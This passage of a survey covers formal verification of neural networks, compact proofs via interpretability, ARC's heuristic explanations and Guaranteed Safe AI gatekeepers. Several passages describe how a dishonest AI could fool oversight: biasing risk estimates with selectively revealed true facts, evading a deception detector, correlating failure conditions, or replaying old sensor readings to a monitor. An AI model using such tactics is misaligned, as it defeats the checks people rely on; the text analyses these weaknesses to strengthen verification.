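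The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks are no longer much of a challenge. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property was false in 47 of those problems.

The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

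| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generating images of a car at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifying photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

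The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, each within a narrow range. The largest network in the whole competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Other properties concern limits on the flow in a power grid, the stability of a drone's controller, or whether a part's predicted life falls when its sensor readings get worse.

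The 94% also makes the field look somewhat better than it is, since almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each. On a set of 60 problems, including many on which α,β-CROWN had already run out of time, the best score was 38.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Of these 1,135 answers, 955 came from a single tool, Agate, whose author found a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The winning tool gave one. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof is harder to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer, so the error is found only if another tool finds a real violation. The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they know in advance, among them networks built from logic puzzles in much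 the way described above.

These tools require more trust than a proof assistant does. Lean's small kernel checks a finished proof, but these tools can report that a property holds without supplying a proof for someone else to check, so users must trust the whole tool. That matters more now that AI writes such tools. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. This is good evidence from testing, but anyone who accepts vibecheck's report that a property holds is still trusting a large program written by an AI. Ladner and colleagues name making such proofs mandatory as a longer-term goal.

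### From small networks to language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition's transformers are a better comparison, because language models are also transformers. The two in its vision-transformer benchmark have 68,000 and 76,000 weights. To make them verifiable, the α,β-CROWN team reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. The property to be verified is robustness to changes of 1/255 in each colour value.

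Attention, the part of a transformer that relates the pieces of an input to one another, is hard to verify because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then converts the resulting scores into proportions using exponentials and division. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the sign of its input is known, but a product remains nonlinear however finely its input range is split. For example, a × (1 − a) is at most 0.25 for a between 0 and 1, but bounding the two factors separately gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the range into halves lowers the bound to 0.5, quarters to 0.375 and eighths to 0.3125, but it never reaches 0.25.

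Longer inputs multiply this work. An attention head may compute a score for every pair of words, so a text of 1,000 words has up to a million scores per head in each layer, and one of 100,000 words has up to ten billion. The set of inputs is also hard to describe for text. Making every pixel of an image slightly brighter is clearly a small change, but changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning.

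The competition's sentence classifiers show what researchers do instead. In this benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network uses those numbers to decide whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each such question, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and used the tools to try to prove that the tiny network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and sentences inside it may not all have the same meaning.

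Faster search helps, but recent speedups are small compared with a gap of this size. Ren and colleagues cut average time by 17–30% on 500 problems by skipping some of the intermediate steps in the tree of cases.

Another approach is to reuse proofs. Proving that no change to any three pixels of a 784-pixel image alters a classifier's answer means covering about 80 million choices of pixels, and many of the proofs will be nearly the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to avoid repeating the shared work. After proving one case, a verification tool takes the ranges of values it found at some middle layer and widens them for as long as the remaining layers still provably give the right answer. The widened ranges form a template. If the ranges for a later case fit inside the template at that layer, the tool can skip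 the remaining layers.

How much this saves depends on how many cases fit. In a seven-layer network with the template after the second layer, each match saves five-sevenths of the work, so a 60% match rate would save at most 43%. But a template has to cover every unit whose sign is undecided in any of the cases it serves. When different cases leave different units undecided, the template becomes too loose for the tool to prove anything from it. Das and colleagues found that match rates vary widely with how the network was trained, and that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their tool, FastCert, predicts when templates will help and skips them otherwise. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

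Templates sometimes carry over to a compressed version of the same network. But a template is verified for particular weights, so somebody has to check it again after retraining, and developers of language models change the weights often.

### A proof that includes the patient

None of the ACAS Xu properties covers what happens after the network gives its advice, so a network whose advice is acceptable at each moment could still lead an aircraft into danger over several minutes. *Vancomycert*, by Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), shows how to combine a proof about a network with a proof about the system that the network controls. The network in this case sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and chooses a dose every twelve hours from the patient's current concentration,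 temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit L, however many doses the patient receives. A network verifier can't prove this directly, because the concentration follows a curve over time and there is no last dose. In the study's model, a dose D adds the following concentration after t hours, where V is the volume of blood and k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes the drug:

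D × k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

The concentration added by a dose rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is the dose times a constant K, which depends on the patient but not on the dose. If the current concentration is c and the network proposes the dose f(c), the total stays within the limit L if c + K × f(c) ≤ L. This inequality is linear, and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can check that it holds for every permitted input.

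The proof assistant Rocq then completes the proof by induction. Suppose the concentration is at most L when a dose is due. The earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall, and the new dose adds at most K × f(c). The total stays at or below L until the next dose is due, and the same argument applies again. Some other tools follow the combined system step by step, but their approximation errors build up, so they can cover only a limited time. Sirman and colleagues credit Teuber and colleagues with an earlier proof that divided the work similarly and gave collision-avoidance networks a guarantee without a time limit.

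The result has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. Rocq takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The model treats the body as a single container of fluid. It also assumes that the patient swallows the drug, although hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections by drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. In the theorem as stated, the running total counts only the doses the controller has given, not any drug already in the blood at the start. A similar argument could probably cover that case. Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients, and a controller that gave everyone almost no drug would satisfy the safety property.

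### Rounding

Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so for inputs between 1 and 2 the output is provably at least 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, numbers near 100,000,000 are spaced 8 apart, so the sum rounds back to 100,000,000 and the output is 0.

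Ordinary networks don't contain anything so extreme, but an untrusted developer could put it there. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that used large weights and rounding to make a verifier that was supposed to be exact give wrong answers. Even without an attacker, results can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

The competition has had this problem too. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers have run the network with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the details of how the network is run. Tools can allow for rounding by widening their bounds, and the developers of one entrant,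 PyRAT, say it does so when running on an ordinary processor. Widening the bounds makes proofs slower and harder to find, but engineers know how to work on the rounding problem.

### Properties nobody can write down

The other limit, which is more serious for AI safety, is that nobody can define concepts such as "dog" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Bollig (2026) remarks in his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would hardly need the network. Robustness is popular partly because it avoids this difficulty. It requires only that similar images get the same answer, not that the answer be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

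"Does not deceive" is harder still. A model may be honest when it says "the bridge is safe", but the same sentence may be a lie after an inspector finds a crack and tells the model. Whether the sentence deceives depends on the state of the bridge, what the model has reason to believe and what the reader will conclude. Inequalities on the model's inputs and outputs include none of these.

One could train a second network to detect deception and prove that the first never produces an answer that the second flags. The competition already has a problem of this form. For its image generators, the property is that a second network estimates the distance to the car in the generated picture correctly. A proof shows that the second network will give the required estimates, but the pictures may not really show a car at that distance, because nobody has proved that the second network is right. A deception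 detector would have the same weakness, and a model that learned to evade it would still satisfy the theorem.

### Small networks in bounded roles

Defenders of this approach can reply that many networks don't need to be large or to do anything as open-ended as conversation. ACAS Xu and the dosing controller have five inputs, a narrow job and requirements that engineers can write down. Verification already works for such networks and finds real faults in them.

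Engineers can also design networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are usually less capable. In the competition's benchmark of networks trained for provable robustness, the best classifier of small photographs into ten classes is right about 85% of the time, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%. Restricting a network's structure can also help. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), studies networks that add up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes one input. A tool can quickly find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a given decision by such a model, whereas an ordinary network can require exponentially many separate proofs. But these models can't represent interactions between inputs, such as a drug that is dangerous only in combination with another.

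Sometimes the network doesn't need to be verified. The dosing property requires that c + K × f(c) ≤ L, so ordinary code could cap every dose at (L − c)/K. The safety proof would then hold for every network, including one that is malicious or too large to verify. This works whenever the code can check each output against the requirement and substitute a safe one if it fails. It doesn't work for robustness, which compares the network's answer with the answers it would give to inputs it hasn't received. It also doesn't ensure that the treatment works, because a malicious controller could stay under the limit by withholding the drug.

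## Explaining a small transformer in order to prove things about it

The tools that verified the ACAS Xu networks work through a network's formulas without any explanation of what the network is doing. Someone who understood the network's algorithm might reach a proof with much less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proving lower bounds on how often very small transformers correctly pick the largest number in a list.

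In their main test, Gross and colleagues used lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers answered correctly for 99.92% of all possible lists. This figure is exact because there are only 64⁴ (16,777,216) lists, and a computer can try every one.

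Trying every list is a valid proof and requires no understanding of the transformer, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the list. There are about 10³⁶ lists of twenty numbers. Gross and colleagues estimate that trying them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

### How the transformer finds the largest number

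Attention determines how much each number in the list influences the answer. In these transformers, a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, and adding 1 to the number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 50, 7, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight, the 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost nothing.

The transformer then copies what it attends to. Each number mainly raises its own score as a possible answer, so 50 scores highest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The last number in the list also affects the output through a direct path, but only slightly.

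Gross and colleagues worked this out by studying one transformer, and measurements on all 151 agreed with it.

### A shorter proof

The most successful shortcut checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because of how attention combines the numbers.

For the list 10, 50, 30, 20, the transformer is right if 50 scores higher than every wrong answer. The gap between the score for 50 and the score for any wrong answer is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Multiplying the gap by the total weight, which is positive, keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term for each number. The sum for this list is exactly halfway between the sums for 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. If the transformer gets both of those lists right, both of their sums are positive, so the sum for the original list is positive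 too.

This argument ignores the order of the numbers. Because order slightly affects the scores, the proof assumes the worst order in each case. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. Longer lists only add more ways of repeating these numbers.

The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% and takes about four million times less computation than trying every list. Similar proofs for transformers that handle five, ten and twenty numbers guarantee 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and run in under two minutes.

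Proofs that consider only two numbers at a time, instead of going through combinations of three, need less computation, but their guarantees are much weaker.

| Proof for lists of four numbers | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
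| The same, with cruder bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

### Why the guarantees get weaker

The last two rows of the table differ by one trick. Suppose one part of the transformer adds y to a score and another adds 10 − y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z is a small disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is always at least 9.9. But bounding the two parts separately means using y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, which only proves that the total is at least −0.1. Bound propagation has the same weakness. The trick moves the average of the second part, 10 − y, into the first before taking the minimum. The y terms then cancel, so only z is left to bound, which gives 9.9 again.

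It works because someone has noticed that the second part depends mostly on y. Where nobody has found such a pattern, a proof has to assume the worst case. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel. A proof based only on their sizes has to allow for a total of 1. With ten thousand such errors, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100.

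Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the table of attention scores. One pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with that pattern loses very little. But calculating the table means multiplying several matrices. When they simplified each matrix first to save work, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, the direct path has almost no effect on the answers, but when they bounded its irregular part with a standard matrix formula alone, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%.

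Some evidence suggests that better explanations give better proofs. When a proof replaced the attention table with its main pattern, the guarantee was generally stronger for transformers whose tables fit the pattern more closely, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantee's strength. All of this evidence comes from one simple transformer design and one family of tasks.

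The guarantees are also weak compared with what testing can provide. A test on 10,000 random lists would typically put the accuracy above 99.8% with 95% confidence. The proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% doesn't depend on a random sample, but the transformer could still fail on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists. Such a guarantee would be useless for a system in which one failure could be catastrophic.

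### Other small networks

In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies gave no useful guarantee, which matters more than the time saved because there are only 14,400 inputs.

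This suggests that compact proofs could also be used to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is. Researchers need such a measure because several explanations often fit the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes in its list of the field's unanswered questions how to judge confidence in an explanation when several fit.

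A more modest goal is to prove which parts of a network matter. A *circuit* is a set of parts that researchers think produces some behaviour. They usually test it by fixing all the other parts at a constant value, such as zero, and checking whether the output stays about the same on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network and used α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region around given images. To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and removed one part at a time, restoring a part if the proof failed without it.

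The experiments used small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition. For handwritten digits, the usual method took less than a second and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of these matched the network throughout the region. Circuits with proofs had about 16 neurons and took ten minutes each to find. For small colour photographs, 47% of the circuits found by the usual method matched the network throughout the region, and finding one with a proof took about 50 minutes.

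Removing parts from a circuit one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions on the values the removed parts may take. But their proofs show only that the circuit imitates the network near certain images, not what the circuit computes or whether its answers are right.

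### Giving up proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded that proofs of this kind would not work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof has to rule out every harmful way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. Proving that something has no pattern is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although nearly every mathematician expects it.

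ARC instead wants to use *heuristic explanations*, which give a best estimate rather than a bound. They treat quantities as independent or random until someone points out a reason not to, such as a pattern, and then the estimate changes.

*Research update*, a post on ARC's work, illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, one can reasonably estimate their sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90, because the digits 0 to 9 average 4.5. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is the exact sum.

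ARC also made a heuristic explanation for the transformers that find the largest number. ARC used roughly the same reasoning as in the 95.3% proof but estimated the small errors instead of assuming the worst case, and the result is much closer to the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

To tell good explanations from bad ones without proof, ARC proposes measuring how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and adding how surprising the explanation itself is. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin.

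ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this result would be a surprise of 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible input pairs. Stating this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each "true" is then less surprising, so the 256 outputs together carry about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107.

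The bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. Describing this takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates, plus one bit for the last gate. Since either a statement or its opposite is always true, the outputs are now fully predictable and add no bits, so the total is 23 bits.

The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but here both are measured in the same unit. An explanation that only lists what the circuit does for each input doesn't reduce the total, because each entry takes one bit. The best explanation in this example is also a proof, whereas the best available explanation for the digits of π may be just that they look random.

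### Estimating rare failures

A practical use for such explanations is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Random testing does this poorly because it rarely finds an example. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one case, while estimating the three probabilities separately would need about three million.

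The estimate is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A model that was trying to cause harm would have a strong reason to make them occur together.

Since 2025 ARC has worked from a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. The explanation would be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. The algorithm must reason from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. People would not need to understand the explanation, which could be as large and as obscure as the network.

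The clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without sampling. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input again roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm tracks the means, variances and correlations of the units from layer to layer, along with further numbers that describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

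Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same computation. With four layers (about 330,000 weights), it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a simpler kind of unit, the advantage grows in proportion to the width of the network.

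The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such event, so its estimate would be zero. The algorithm outperformed the other methods down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

*Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier experiments with small language models, reports that methods which look inside the model beat naive sampling there too. But Wu and colleagues' accuracy results are for random networks, and trained weights are far from random. Perhaps for this reason, using their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one worked slightly less well than ordinary training. Their theorem also describes the average error over many random networks, so it gives no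 guarantee for a network that someone has chosen to fool the algorithm.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that nobody at ARC has a clear definition of reasoning from structure. It also says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator uses structure that someone has pointed out, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The test networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) have only 8 to 1,408 weights, yet *AlgZoo* says that the field is not close to fully understanding them. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director called the programme "an ambitious bet".

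### When a stronger AI writes the explanation

Gross and colleagues found their explanations by hand, which is hardly possible for a large model. A more capable AI might find such explanations instead, and a weaker checker could then confirm the result.

For compact proofs, this works in principle. Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem shows that a program never overstates the accuracy of any transformer of the given design, and the calculation runs that program on the actual weights. A bad explanation can make the resulting bound too low but not too high, so a dishonest AI could waste people's time without getting a false guarantee accepted. Gross and colleagues wrote their general theorems by hand, so an untrusted AI would have to supply its own in a form that a proof assistant could check. People would have to trust the proof assistant's kernel, the program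 that does the calculation, the treatment of rounding and the specification. Nobody knows whether a useful short proof exists for a large model, and if none does, a more capable prover wouldn't help.

Heuristic explanations don't have this protection, because a prover can bias the estimate without saying anything false. Eleven of the twenty square-root digits are below 4.5, and they add up to 18. A prover who reveals only those eleven lowers the estimate from 90 to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5, although the true sum is 78. If the sum were the risk of a catastrophe, an AI trying to look safe could lower the estimate in the same way, using only facts that the checker could confirm.

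The matching sampling principle would not prevent this even if it were true, because it guarantees that a good explanation exists, which is closer to completeness than to soundness. ARC noticed a related problem in its first version of the principle, which an explanation could satisfy by simply stating the average output. The revised version requires the estimates to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Stating one answer is therefore no longer enough, but the estimate can still be bad if an adversary chooses the explanation.

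Before a weaker checker could rely on an explanation from an untrusted AI, someone would have to show that no selection of true facts can push the estimated risk far below the real risk. Failing that, the checker would need a reliable way to find important facts the AI had left out. The estimator would also have to work on trained networks, including any whose weights someone had chosen to mislead it.

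That last requirement may be impossible to meet from the weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing from its code except what the program does on each input. If someone scrambled a network in this way, studying its finished weights would not reveal the hidden algorithm. ARC therefore plans to follow the whole of training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It hopes that this would take no more computation than training. But a checker using this method would need the training record as well as the finished network and an explanation, and the trusted base would have to include whoever kept that record.

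## Guarantees about the physical world: Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

A proof about a network's outputs can only cover what happens to people if it includes a description of how those outputs affect them. The vancomycin proof used a formula for how the drug builds up in a patient's blood. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed using a similar kind of description for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. The co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

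### World model, specification and verifier

"Guaranteed Safe AI" refers to AI systems that come with a numerical safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification stating which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

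The formal version starts from a policy π, the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

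The world model returns a set because modellers often can't put a probability on what people will do. They can instead describe everything a person might do and require the proof to hold for all of it.

None of this requires understanding the AI's policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, so a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

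| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Machine-learned causal models that people test against known science (2) or that experts audit in full (3) | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics (4), or a property that holds in every possible world, so that no model is needed (5) |
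| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges (1), or plain language that an opaque AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties (6), or everything people want in every situation (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee (0), or increasingly thorough tests (1–5) | Searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever (6–7) | A search that has covered a known share of cases (8), a sound bound or a proof (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

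For strong guarantees, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low one on another. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, would rank at level 9 for the verifier but only level 3 for the specification. A system's world model can also mix levels, representing the system's own sensors very accurately and the people around it much more roughly.

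### A gatekeeper for a dam

The most practical way to use these components is as a *gatekeeper*. The AI proposes actions, and each one goes ahead only if its certificate passes the check. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and the water must never rise above 1,000 cm. According to the world model, the river adds between 0 and 30 cm a day, and the gates can release up to 40 cm a day. When the water is at 980 cm, the AI proposes releasing only 5 cm that day, to save water for generating electricity. The level could then reach 980 + 30 − 5 = 1,005 cm, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal. It would accept a release of 10 cm. If the AI proposes nothing acceptable, the backup opens the gates fully, which lowers the water by at least 10 cm a day unless the reservoir runs dry.

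If the water starts at or below 1,000 cm, it never rises above that level, because every accepted action keeps it within the limit, and so does the backup. This is true even if the AI is malicious, and nobody has to examine its weights.

But the specification doesn't mention the village downstream, which the AI could flood by releasing 40 cm at once. The world model can also be wrong. If a storm adds 60 cm a day, the water rises by 20 cm a day even with the gates fully open. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to the backup if any appear. A monitor could detect the storm, but switching wouldn't save the dam, because the backup relies on the same limit of 30 cm. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup therefore makes weaker assumptions about the road and has fewer rules to satisfy.

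### Certified Control: a gatekeeper for a car

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, built a gatekeeper of this kind for a small self-driving car. Aircraft already use backup controllers. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller and a simpler one, based on the 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Cars are harder because their software first has to work out what is on the road, usually with large neural networks. If the gatekeeper relies on those networks, they become part of the trusted base. The gatekeeper could use separate, simple perception software, but that would either mistake snowflakes for obstacles or miss motorcycles. Software good enough to avoid both mistakes would probably be too complex to verify.

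Jackson and colleagues solve this by having the main system interpret the scene and give the gatekeeper, which they call a monitor, evidence it can check. The evidence comes from lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures how far away each one is reflected. If a beam is reflected from 40 metres away, nothing closer blocked it. To continue driving, the main system must send the monitor a selection of these readings. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the main system can leave readings out but can't invent them.

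The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings cover the lane from edge to edge and top to bottom, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If the gaps are at most 10 cm wide and 20 cm high, any obstacle larger than that in both directions would have blocked at least one beam, so no such obstacle is within the stopping distance.

In snow, some beams hit snowflakes. The main system removes those readings with a fairly complex algorithm and sends the rest, which are usually still dense enough. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's readings too, the remaining readings have a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

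The researchers tested this on a car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car drive through confetti when the road was otherwise clear. When they altered the main system so that it ignored the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the controller, which used no machine learning, had 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs its checks correctly, and used an automatic solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 readings.

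A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same gap, so the monitor stops the car for both. It can also miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the beams. The sensors and brakes remain in the trusted base. The signatures would also need to cover the time of each reading, or a dishonest controller could send old readings from an empty road. Braking can itself be dangerous, and Jackson and colleagues admit that a bug in the main system could make the monitor brake on a clear road.

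Even so, this is good evidence that a tiny checker can supervise much more complex software in the physical world. The checker works because laser readings are direct evidence that the road is clear. When an AI proposes a medical treatment or sends an email, no sensor reading can show that the action will do no harm, so the gatekeeper has to rely on a world model's prediction.

### When the world model is wrong

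Suppose a proof bounds the probability of failure at one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Nothing is known about what happens in that case, so the bound has to assume failure:

P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is therefore about 1%, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Lowering the proof's figure to one in a billion would barely change the bound, while halving the doubt about the model would halve it. The true risk may be lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to disaster. But the 1% doubt about the model is a judgement, and nobody can reliably measure it for a model of something like an economy.

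Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model has at most an ε probability of being wrong at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and 7.5% for thirty days. They suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps with gradual changes, but only if someone notices them and corrects the model in between.

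In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats they are worried about.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

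They also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can make complicated plans that work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI could cause a catastrophe by predicting one chain of events well, while a safety proof has to cover every chain that leads to harm and use a model that people can check.

Their best answer is to use deliberately broad models. The model can allow every movement a pedestrian could make, instead of predicting where the pedestrian will walk. The proof then can't fail because of a wrong prediction, but it may rule out almost every action. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared still covers 7.5 metres in the next second, and a person can run 3 metres in that time. If the model allows someone standing 7.5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side to run into the road, the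 car can't safely pass them, so it would have to drive very slowly on an ordinary street.

In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, a critic called it "risible" to claim that such broad models could be both sound and useful. The discussion also covers how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, so that a proof could rule out manipulation (*In response to critiques*). The first criticism is too strong for dams and power grids, because engineers often know firm limits on what can happen. It looks right for human psychology, since nobody has a useful list of everything that might persuade someone to do something harmful.

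The guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions about the world are true, and monitoring the system in use checks whether they are. This answers the critic's other objection, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### An AI that estimates the risk of each action

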